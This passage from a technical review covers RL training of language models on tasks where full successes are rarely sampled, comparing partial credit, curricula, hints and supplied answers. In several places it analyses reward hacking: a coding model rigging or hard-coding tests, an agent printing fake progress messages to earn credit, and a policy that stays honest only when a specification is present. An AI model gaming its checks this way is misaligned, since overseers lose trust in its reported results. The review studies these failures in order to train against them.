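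The main experiment used 742 training tasks and 100 test tasks from a family called HAS. Each task requires a program that accepts a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and rejects it otherwise. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, produced no full solution in 128 attempts per task.

Each training step used 48 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. Sun and colleagues compared three reward schemes:

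- **Pass or fail.** Only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Training stalled.
- **Credit per test case.** The reward was the share of tests passed. It rose at first but leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
- **Credit per test case, then pass or fail.** After a warm-up with partial credit, the researchers switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The share of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the test tasks.

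Training stalled with partial credit but worked after switching away from it, likely in part because partial credit rewarded near misses too much. Suppose that among 16 programs, one passes every test, seven pass 90% and eight pass 50%. With credit per test case, the full solution gets an advantage of +1.4 and each of the seven near misses gets +0.9, so together the near misses influence the update far more than the full solution does. With a pass-or-fail reward, the full solution gets +3.9 and every other program gets a negative advantage.

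Sun and colleagues also tried to make the sudden rise happen earlier. In one version, they saved successful programs and added up to three of them to the rollouts when the same task came up again. The rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level, probably because the saved programs came from older policies. In another version, which also used saved programs, they showed the model the test cases it had failed and let it continue writing. The rise again came earlier, but training was less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the failures.

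Written feedback can provide more information if the model interprets it first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, trained a related 4-billion-parameter model on HAS tasks. After each failure, the model explained in writing what had gone wrong and added general lessons to a running list. A copy of the model given these notes then supplied a target probability for every token of the attempt, and training moved the original model toward those targets. With one attempt per task and a single pass through the data, accuracy reached 35.8%, compared with 0.57% for an earlier self-distillation method.

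Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA to test how far learned skills carry over. In these tasks, the model writes Python programs that predict the positions of bouncing objects. The base model could already solve some basic tasks, so a pass-or-fail reward was enough. After training, the model solved 70–85% of new basic tasks, 15–50% of medium ones and less than 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of tasks in several combinations of skills it had practiced separately. But it solved almost none of the tasks whose starting conditions produce perfectly repeating motion. This experiment had no partial-credit stage, so its results show the limits of transfer after reinforcement learning in general.

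### Whether the model sampled the solutions it learned

Sun and colleagues present the sudden rise as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the base model could not carry out. Full solutions were rare after the warm-up, but the policy must have sampled some. The published settings have no KL penalty, so in the pass-or-fail stage a group without a full solution contributed nothing to the update. The 450 steps before the rise produced about 345,600 programs. Even if the success rate had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the upper limit reported for training with partial credit, about 35 of these would have been full solutions.

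It is less clear how rare full solutions were before the warm-up. If all 100 test tasks are about equally hard, 12,800 failures show only that the success rate was below about 1 in 4,300, so the warm-up may not have changed the rate of full solutions. The stalled pass-or-fail run is better evidence that it did, because that run tried another 76,800 programs every 100 steps. The researchers saw similar sudden rises with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other tasks, but their published settings list only one random seed.

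The sudden rise in success is not evidence that the model suddenly discovered the solution either. In the two-response calculation with exact gradients, a response that starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000 stays below 1% for 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%. Ordinary policy gradient would therefore produce a long plateau and a steep rise even if the model had been sampling the solution from the start. The term "grokking" originally described networks that memorize their training data and only much later start to generalize, whereas in DELTA, success on the training tasks themselves rose late.

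The strategy was also not entirely new to the model. In a failed attempt printed in the paper, the base model proposes tracking the pattern with a finite-state machine, which is the standard approach and the one the trained model used. But the base model's program rejects a robot as soon as one color breaks the pattern, instead of going back to an earlier state and continuing to look. Training taught the model to carry out the idea correctly in an unfamiliar language.

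DELTA shows that partial credit can get a model past the barrier. From the same starting point, pass-or-fail training failed on its own but worked after a warm-up with partial credit.

### Easier tasks as stepping stones

Training on easier tasks first can have a similar effect without changing the reward. Sun and colleagues trained a model on three basic Manufactoria families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. When the intermediate tasks involved matching patterns of colors, the model mastered HAS almost completely. When they involved comparing the colors as binary numbers, its success rate on HAS stayed low. The intermediate tasks had to teach a skill that HAS needs, and their difficulty alone was not enough.

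*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* found the same on a path-finding puzzle. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find the way from the center of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. It never succeeded before training, and training on these puzzles alone didn't help. It learned to solve them when training included an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes. Two easier mixtures failed. When the added puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and when their branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Training on all of these sizes together worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which easy tasks will help.

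Easier tasks can even lead to solutions that the base model never produces in full. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, so they knew exactly what it had learned before RL. The model then had to reduce a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. Working step by step took too many tokens on harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several steps into one.

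The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The researchers then trained it on three easier levels with a pass-or-fail reward, after which it could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. During training, the model first became more reliable at the ordinary steps. Valid shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500. The model could find and practice these shortcuts on easier problems, where they earned rewards, and then combine them on harder ones. A full solution can therefore be missing from the base model's samples even when the model can find the parts needed to build it.

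### Credit for intermediate steps

Test cases score a finished program, while other methods score the steps along the way. In theory, perfect step scores can greatly shorten the search, but imperfect ones may fail to teach the task even when they provide plenty of signal. In the path-finding study, the researchers estimated the value of each step by having a stronger model finish the partial solution. They tried two stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the puzzles. About half or more of the steps received a non-zero score, yet the trained model solved no puzzles and often produced repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the model in training. A step is useful only if the model in training can continue from it, which a stronger model's success does not show.

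Scoring steps can also be a poor use of compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each math solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each point. A segment earned credit if it raised the share of correct endings. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the extra endings took up 91% of all generated tokens. With an equal token budget, the model trained on step scores made 50 updates instead of 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was still 7.8 points behind. The model could already solve these problems some of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on problems where ordinary GRPO has no signal, though most of the extra endings would fail there too.

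### Scores from reward models

In RLHF, the reward model already gives continuous scores, so responses nearly always differ in reward. The size of these differences matters, as does whether they favor better behavior. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure their size as the variance in reward across the policy's own responses to each prompt. They prove that, as variance shrinks, the time policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

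Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two responses correctly. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy quickly if it scores one good response far above the rest. But their upper bound on the training time is still proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of that good response. Continuous scores therefore don't remove the difficulty of learning responses that the policy rarely samples.

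They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for people's true preferences.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
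| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version of the true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. The early gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because gains from the learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse. These runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation. GRPO's division would undo a uniform squeeze, but it cannot create a useful ranking among responses that are all equally bad.

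A model's responses to a prompt are often all equally bad when the task differs from what the model did in pretraining. In their earlier work on vanishing gradients, Razin and colleagues used graded measures of text quality on seven datasets. When asked a question about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, and all its responses got about the same low score. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with so little variation in score, and reinforcement learning improved responses to those prompts less than responses to others. Razin and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise when developers try to reverse a model's behavior, since every likely response shows the behavior they want to remove.

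### Reinforcing the least bad response

Partial credit helps only if the policy can reach the intended behavior through changes that raise its score along the way. In PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the program has to put colors at the front of the tape, but painters can only add them to the end. With credit for each test case passed, the model's score rose a little and then leveled off. The model never produced a full solution, so switching to pass-or-fail scoring, which worked on HAS, would have left nothing to reward.

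The score can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose the coding model rigs the visible tests in all eight attempts. Seven attempts pass two of the 12 hidden tests, and the eighth passes three because it hard-codes one more output that happens to be right. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same advantage a lone honest repair would get under a pass-or-fail reward. Training then makes this kind of hard-coding more common. The average score goes up, but the model is no closer to an honest repair and may now be less likely to try one.

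Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, propose never letting the baseline fall below the lowest score that counts as correct. In the example, if only a perfect score counts, all eight attempts get negative advantages (−0.83 for the seven and −0.75 for the eighth, without dividing by the standard deviation). In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether coding answers were correct did better at judging math answers with this change than with ordinary GRPO, and training on math likewise gave better results on coding. But a fixed baseline does not change the expected gradient, so on average the update still favors the eighth attempt over the other seven. The rule prevents a single update from rewarding a failure, but it cannot correct a score that ranks failures in the wrong order.

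Partial credit also gives the model more ways to cheat. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) rewards an agent for each stage its program completes, such as loading data or training a model, and detects these stages from messages the program prints. If the agent wrote those messages itself, it could earn credit by printing them without doing the work, so a separate copy of the model, kept fixed during training, inserts them instead. Replacing the checker with a learned score for each step carries a similar risk, which *VeriGate* (2026) describes as over-optimizing an imperfect signal. When full solutions are too rare to sample, the training data can't show that a high partial score no longer reflects progress.

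## Experiments that guide sampling with hints and partial solutions

When full solutions are too rare to sample, a trainer can use guided exploration, which adds a hint to the prompt during training. The hint might be the opening of a known solution, which the model then completes. Some rollouts then succeed, so the trainer can compare successes with failures. The coding model might get a note explaining which function contains the bug and why it fails, to make an honest repair easier. The training has worked if the model still repairs the bug honestly at test time, without the note.

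The model still writes its own rollouts, but the hint gives it outside information, so someone has to know at least part of a good response before training starts.

### One problem with and without a hint

One problem that Qu and colleagues used concerns n positive numbers arranged in a circle, where n is at least 4k. Each number is divided by the square root of the sum of its own square and the squares of the next k numbers, and the n results are added. The task is to find the smallest upper bound on this total. The problem comes from a hard set in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed every problem in all 128 attempts.

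The hint is the opening of a written solution, and it only suggests trying the numbers 1, x, x² and so on, with a small x. This makes the next step much easier to see. Each of the first n − k numbers is far larger than the k numbers after it, so its term is close to 1. For each of the last k numbers, the next k include the 1 at the start of the circle, so its term is close to 0. The total therefore approaches n − k, and the model only has to work out whether any other choice of numbers does better.

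Suppose a model solves a problem like this once in 10,000 tries without the hint and 20% of the time with it. The hint then raises the chance that a group of eight tries contains both successes and failures from 0.08% to 83%.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured the effect on 147 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts. They showed it growing portions of a solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

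| Share of the solution shown | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Some problems stayed unsolved even with the whole solution in view, partly because DeepSeek-V3.2 had gotten 11 of the 147 wrong.

### Mixing hinted and unhinted problems

Entropy bonuses and other common ways to widen exploration had not helped on the hard set, so Qu and colleagues developed a guided method called POPE. For each problem, they try prefixes of a known solution at several evenly spaced lengths and keep the shortest one that lets the base model succeed at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They prompt the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. They then train on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems, keeping each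 problem's hint fixed throughout.

The table compares training without and with hints. All scores come from prompts without hints:

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 49.6% → 53.1% | 31.0% → 37.8% | 63.8% → 67.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 57.2% → 58.8% | 37.2% → 38.1% | 62.8% → 67.2% |
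| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 61.9% → 62.0% | 37.0% → 40.5% | 60.1% → 70.4% |

The model was trained on the hard problems, so only AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, test it on new problems. When the model trained on hard problems alone, the hints raised its average success rate by only two points, because plain training was already making some progress, but they raised coverage at 16 attempts by almost ten points. The hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. Without hints, the easy problems almost stopped progress on the hard ones, and adding hints restored it. In that case, the hints added almost nothing on AIME but still improved results on HMMT, which is usually harder.

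### Why practice with hints can carry over

POPE never trains the model to write the hint, so it is not obvious why succeeding with the hint should help the model solve problems without it. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to finish a solution from a promising point partway through. Without the hint, it then only has to reach that point or one close to it, which is easier than finding the whole solution.

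Reasoning models also tend to go back over earlier steps. When the model rechecks or re-derives part of the hint, it practices getting from the original problem to the promising point in its own words. This makes hinted and unhinted attempts more similar.

To test this, the researchers told the model to use the hint without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning it. The model then solved more of the hinted problems but did worse on the unhinted ones. On the circle problem, the model trained with the ordinary instruction considered the idea behind the hint, which is to make the later numbers far smaller than the earlier ones, but it did not find the sequence 1, x, x². The model trained to use hints silently tried equal numbers and then looked for a standard inequality.

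The change in pass rates is good evidence that transfer depends on how the model uses the hint, though a single pair of answers proves little. The idea that hinted and unhinted attempts pass through similar internal states remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure those states.

### Adjusting and withdrawing the hint

A hint that works at the start of training can make problems too easy later. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with the hint, only about a third of groups of eight attempts contain a failure. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that the best hint brings the success rate close to 50%, so the hint has to change as the model improves.

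SAGE first tries a problem with no hint and moves to stronger hints only while every rollout fails. The model writes the hints itself by condensing a reference solution into a plan. On about 4,500 very hard prompts, hints from the current version of the model beat hints from the untrained version by 2.0 points, even when the untrained version had supplied ten different hints for each prompt. SAGE also did better on average than a method that used hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2, perhaps because a model can follow its own plans more easily.

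Self-written hints still depend on outside information, because the model is given a reference solution when it writes them. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also tested a self-correction version of its hint method. The model solved 0.7% of the hard training problems afterward, the same as with ordinary GRPO. Versions whose hints could draw on a reference solution reached 1.4% and 2.7%. The outside information can be as little as a final answer. In STaR (2022), the model is given the correct answer and explains how to reach it.

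The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* instead controls the length of a solution prefix. Every ten training steps, it adjusts the prefixes to keep the success rate near 50%, with somewhat longer prefixes for harder problems. Over the last fifth of training, it shortens them to zero. On new hard problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 48.2%, compared with 36.2% for PrefixRL, which fixes prefix lengths before training. The model still reached 44.8% when the prefixes were not removed at the end of training, so most of the skill had already transferred to problems without prefixes.

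Zhu and Han's method gives the model steps from DeepSeek-V3.2's solution as a hint. It picks the number of steps at random, from zero up to a ceiling that starts at the full solution. When at least half the rollouts succeed with fewer steps than the ceiling, the ceiling drops to that number and never rises again. By the end of training, about 60% of prompts contained no hint, compared with about 40% for an earlier method that can increase the amount of help again.

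Each of these methods beat ordinary GRPO, by very different margins:

| Hints | Model | Test | GRPO | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written plans (SAGE) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average of six math benchmarks | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Self-written plans (SAGE) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of six math benchmarks | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Self-written plans (SAGE) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average of six math benchmarks | 68.7% | 70.0% |
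| Adjusted prefixes | Qwen3-0.6B | New hard math problems | 19.6% | 41.8% |
| Adjusted prefixes | Qwen3-1.7B | New hard math problems | 30.1% | 48.2% |
| Adjusted prefixes | Qwen3-4B | New hard math problems | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Steps from a stronger model | Qwen3-0.6B | Average of nine benchmarks | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| Steps from a stronger model | Qwen3-1.7B | Average of nine benchmarks | 44.3% | 47.3% |

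The rows are not directly comparable, because the training problems and tests differ. SAGE trained on a broad mix of problems, many of which the models could already solve, so hints could help less. It also took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. A faster version, which adjusts the hints once per pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and kept part of the gain. Training with adjusted prefixes used the same amount of compute as GRPO, apart from an initial calibration.

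Zhu and Han trained with hints on only 128 problems, all of which the 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times. Their GRPO runs used 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty, so the comparison changes both the problems and the hints. The gain in coverage was still unusually large. With 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model solved 57.8%, the GRPO version 60.0% and the version trained with hints 70.0%.

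On 22 new problems that this base model had failed 64 times, ordinary GRPO raised the success rate from 0.6% to 23.9%, and training with hints raised it to 31.8%. Most of the improvement was therefore available without hints, from practice on other problems. But Zhu and Han found that after 1,200 steps of GRPO, more than three-quarters of the 147 hard problems in the training set still went unsolved in eight attempts.

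### Success with a hint is a different goal

Training with hints rewards the model for succeeding on prompts that users will never write. Agrawal and colleagues call this the off-context problem. Developers want to raise the model's success rate on the original prompt, J, but training with hints raises its success rate on the hinted prompt, J_hint.

They show how far apart these goals can be with a model that chooses between two approaches. A shortcut always works with the hint and never without it. A robust approach works with probability β in either case. If the model takes the shortcut with probability θ, then

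J = (1 − θ)β and J_hint = θ + (1 − θ)β

The policy that maximizes J_hint always takes the shortcut, so it succeeds on every hinted prompt in training but always fails in use. J is highest when the model never takes the shortcut.

Adding unhinted prompts may not be enough to prevent this. With equal numbers of hinted and unhinted prompts, as in POPE, the average success rate is θ/2 + (1 − θ)β, so training still favors the shortcut unless β is above one half, and on a hard problem β is close to zero. This is a worst case, though, because the example assumes that the model takes the shortcut equally often with and without the hint, while a real model's behavior can depend on whether the hint is there.

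In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) observed such a shortcut when they showed a model the full solution to every problem during training. The model quickly earned high rewards by reading off the answer in a few words, but it did poorly without the solution. In a simpler simulation, accuracy without the solution fell to 1%, the level of chance.

### Correcting for the hint

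Agrawal and colleagues keep the hinted rollouts but train the model on the original prompt. To allow for the difference, they multiply each rollout's contribution by

π(y | x) / π(y | x with the hint)

The ratio is the response's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. It is close to 1 if the model finds a solution mostly by itself and tiny if the model copies the solution from the hint, so a copied solution earns almost no credit.

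In the earlier case, the success rate is 1 in 10,000 without the hint and 20% with it. The average ratio is therefore 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, for successes and 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25, for failures. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the expected update is then exactly the ordinary policy gradient for the unhinted prompt.

That exactness is a drawback for very rare responses, because even an exact policy gradient is slow to make them common. Hints produce successes that training would otherwise miss, but an exact correction removes almost all the extra weight those successes would have had in the update.

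OC-GRPO, the version that Agrawal and colleagues trained, reduces credit less because it corrects each token separately. Suppose a successful response has 500 tokens, and the hint made ten of them more likely, with a ratio of 0.4 each. The ratio for the whole response is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Under per-token correction, those ten tokens get 40% of their credit and the other 490 keep all of theirs. The proof of exactness does not cover per-token correction, which may be part of why OC-GRPO can learn from hints at a useful speed.

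They trained three Qwen2.5 models, each on math problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts, and reimplemented POPE for comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures are averages over three runs. The others come from single runs:

| Model size | Three math benchmarks: GRPO | POPE | OC-GRPO | Hard training problems: GRPO | POPE | OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
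| 3 billion | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

OC-GRPO had the highest benchmark average at every size. Two other methods without the correction scored below ordinary GRPO on the smaller models. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that small models transfer less from hinted to unhinted prompts. But POPE scored slightly higher than GRPO at both smaller sizes.

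The order reverses on the hard training problems, where POPE did slightly better than OC-GRPO with two of the models and far better with the third. With that third model, OC-GRPO barely improved on GRPO. The calculation would predict this, since the correction removes credit from exactly the successes the model could not have reached alone. The benchmark averages therefore overstate how useful the correction is for teaching a response that the policy almost never samples.

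### Copying guided successes to the original prompt

A trainer could also skip the correction and treat hinted rollouts as answers to the original prompt. When Liao and colleagues tried this with SAGE, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%, and in a similar test by Agrawal and colleagues, the reward collapsed.

Phan and colleagues found a version that works, called RGPO. The model first attempts each problem without hints, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it on those attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next pass through the data reveals one more segment of a reference solution, and if any attempt succeeds, the next pass reveals one fewer. When a hinted answer scores higher than all the unhinted ones, supervised training teaches the model to give that answer to the prompt without the hint. Unlike the failed versions, RGPO imitates only successful answers and never penalizes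 hinted failures, which may be why it stays stable.

The supervised step also avoids the slow start of policy gradient. In a two-response model, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected time to learn a response with starting probability p₀ grows at most in proportion to log(1/p₀) if strong enough hints succeed at some minimum rate. But the step is only loosely on-policy, because the model wrote the answer but would almost never have given it to the prompt it now trains on.

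In their simulation, each hard problem required four difficult decisions drawn from eight recurring types, and the reference solutions were wrong about three of those types. GRPO solved none of the new hard problems, while RGPO solved 99.5% of them after copying an average of only 7.4 successful hinted answers per run. Training directly on the flawed reference solutions reached 12.8%, and RGPO did about as badly when it copied hinted answers without checking them.

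On a real model, Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO raised the average score on four math benchmarks to 26.8%, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier method that used outside guidance. The gain is substantial but much smaller than the simulation's rise from 0% to 99.5%, probably because real problems share fewer of their difficult steps.

### What would count as a hint for aligned behavior

For the coding model, a hint could be the first lines of an honest repair, much like a solution prefix. It could also be a specification in the prompt that prohibits editing or special-casing the tests and requires the model to report failure if it cannot find a fix. Suppose the specification raised the rate of honest repairs from one in a million to 20%. Most groups of eight attempts would then include at least one honest repair and so provide a training signal. The developers could reward the honest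 repairs, gradually remove the specification and measure how the model behaves without it.

None of these experiments tested a removable specification. They rewarded correct answers to math problems, so they support the idea only by analogy. The analogy is weak because a math hint supplies part of a solution that the model has trouble finding, whereas a specification may call for something the model already knows how to do. The model might then easily learn to follow the specification, but it could also easily learn to repair bugs honestly when the specification is present and rig the tests when it is absent. Such a policy would score perfectly on prompts with the specification and be no better than before on the rest. Including prompts without the specification in training would reveal the problem to developers, but training on those prompts could not correct it while every rollout from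 them still rigged the tests.

Copying honest repairs onto the original prompt, as RGPO does with math solutions, would address this shortcut more directly, because the model would practice honesty without seeing a specification. A few examples might be enough if honesty, like the recurring decisions in the simulation, is a single habit that applies to most bugs. Whether it is would have to be tested on something other than math problems.

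The method would also depend heavily on the checker's accuracy. Math answers are easy to verify, but if the checker accepted subtle test-rigging as a legitimate repair, the method would train the model to copy it.

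## Experiments that add answers the model did not write

Hints help only if the model can turn them into a good answer. If it can't, a person or a stronger model can write an honest repair for the coding model to train on. This is off-policy injection, and its most common form is supervised fine-tuning.

### Why supplied answers escape the sampling barrier

Supervised fine-tuning raises log π(y* | x), the log-probability of an answer y* supplied in the training data, so the model does not have to sample y* to learn from it. As in the two-response calculation, the gradient lacks the factor of π(y* | x) that makes the policy gradient weak for rare answers.

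The same holds for each token. If the model gives the next token of the supplied answer probability π, fine-tuning pushes that token's logit up by 1 − π. For a token with probability 0.001, the push is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1.

A trainer could instead put supplied answers into reinforcement learning and reward them there. The standard correction is to multiply each answer's contribution by the importance ratio, as Agrawal and colleagues did for hinted rollouts:

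w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where μ is the probability that the answer's source gave it. As with hints, the exact correction brings back the ordinary on-policy gradient, including its factor of π. Suppose a teacher model repairs the bug honestly half the time and the coding model does so once in a million tries. The ratio is then 0.000002. The teacher supplies a success in every second sample, but each success counts for almost nothing.

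The ratio can also be far too large. If a stored failure contains a token that its source gave a probability of 0.01 and the current policy gives 0.5, the ratio is 50. PPO uses the more pessimistic of the clipped and unclipped values, which for a failure with a large ratio is the unclipped one, so the token gets 50 times the usual penalty.

Clipping can also stop a rare success from becoming common. Suppose the trainer saves a success when its probability is 1 in 10,000 and keeps that probability as the denominator of the ratio. Once the probability reaches 1.2 in 10,000, clipping switches off the gradient, however often the trainer reuses the answer. If the trainer instead resets the denominator to the current probability before every batch, gains of 20% can compound, and 47 batches would take the answer's probability past 50%. But the ratio then no longer corrects for anything, and the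 trainer treats the answer as if the policy had just written it, which is close to supervised fine-tuning. The methods below differ largely in how much of the correction they give up.

### One outside answer in each group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which adds outside answers to GRPO groups. For each math problem, the model writes seven rollouts, and the eighth is a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. If the model's seven attempts all fail, the outside solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125 (LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation). If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates the outside solutions most on problems it can't solve.

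The importance ratio calls for DeepSeek-R1's probability for every token. The researchers set it to 1, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. The ratio then equals π, and the push on a supplied token is π(1 − π) times the advantage. This version mostly reinforced tokens that the model already considered likely. Entropy collapsed faster than in on-policy training, and an early lead in accuracy disappeared. The researchers therefore replaced the ratio π with π / (π + 0.1), which shifts the weight toward unlikely tokens. With an advantage of 1, the pushes compare as follows:

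| Model's probability for the supplied token | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain ratio | LUFFY's adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.000001 | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

LUFFY's adjustment strengthens the push on tokens with a probability below about 22%, but by at most a factor of ten. A one-in-a-million token still gets a push 100,000 times weaker than it would under fine-tuning. LUFFY should therefore work well for a long answer made of mildly unusual tokens, even if the whole answer is extremely improbable, but poorly for an answer that depends on one token the model almost never chooses.

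Yan and colleagues also prove that the unadjusted method approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the ratios are bounded. This doesn't guarantee that the model learns the supplied answers, because the gradient is also close to zero when the policy almost never gives a good answer.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for on-policy training. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a set of hard problems, its reward fell to zero with on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY.

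### Fine-tuning only on the hardest questions

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) first compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with each for 120 steps and tracking its accuracy on 1,000 questions. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the model had answered correctly in at least three of eight attempts before training. Fine-tuning did better on questions the model had failed all eight times, but also made it fail some questions it used to solve. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so the model might have solved many of the questions it failed eight times if given more attempts.

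The ReLIFT method runs ordinary reinforcement learning and sets aside each question the model gets wrong in every rollout. It pairs each of these questions with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 and takes one fine-tuning step whenever it has enough pairs for a batch. ReLIFT averaged 52.6% on five math benchmarks and one general one, compared with 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone. It used 8,640 outside solutions, whereas fine-tuning on the full dataset used about 46,000.

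The timing of the fine-tuning steps made a large difference. Training collapsed when a fine-tuning step on the same batch followed every reinforcement learning step. Accuracy also fell when the researchers spaced the fine-tuning steps evenly or used them on easier questions.

### Faulty baselines and the case for fine-tuning first

The simpler alternative is a supervised warm start, in which developers fine-tune the model on outside solutions and then switch to reinforcement learning. LUFFY and ReLIFT both beat warm starts in their own papers, but software bugs probably weakened those baselines.

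Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in popular training software. Training programs often split a batch into pieces and add up the gradients. In one common configuration of the DeepSpeed library, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimizer. The second bug gave every piece the same weight, even if some contained far more text than others. Fixing both raised a fine-tuned model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%. The DeepSpeed bug, which caused most of the drop in scores, weakened the LUFFY paper's fine-tuning baselines but not LUFFY's own training. Limozin and colleagues also fixed the second bug in LUFFY and ReLIFT before rerunning them. They could not confirm the exact setup behind ReLIFT's fine-tuning baselines.

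The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Run | Six math benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy only | LUFFY paper | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | LUFFY paper | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | LUFFY paper | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | LUFFY paper | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 2026 rerun | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 2026 rerun | 57.0% | 59.9% |
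| LUFFY | 2026 rerun | 46.3% | 58.0% |
| ReLIFT | 2026 rerun | 48.8% | 56.2% |

The warm start also beat 53.2%, the best math average reported for any of five mixed methods. One of the five, Prefix-RFT, has the model continue partial expert solutions. A shorter version of the warm start, with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, reached 55.6% and used about 55% as much compute as LUFFY.

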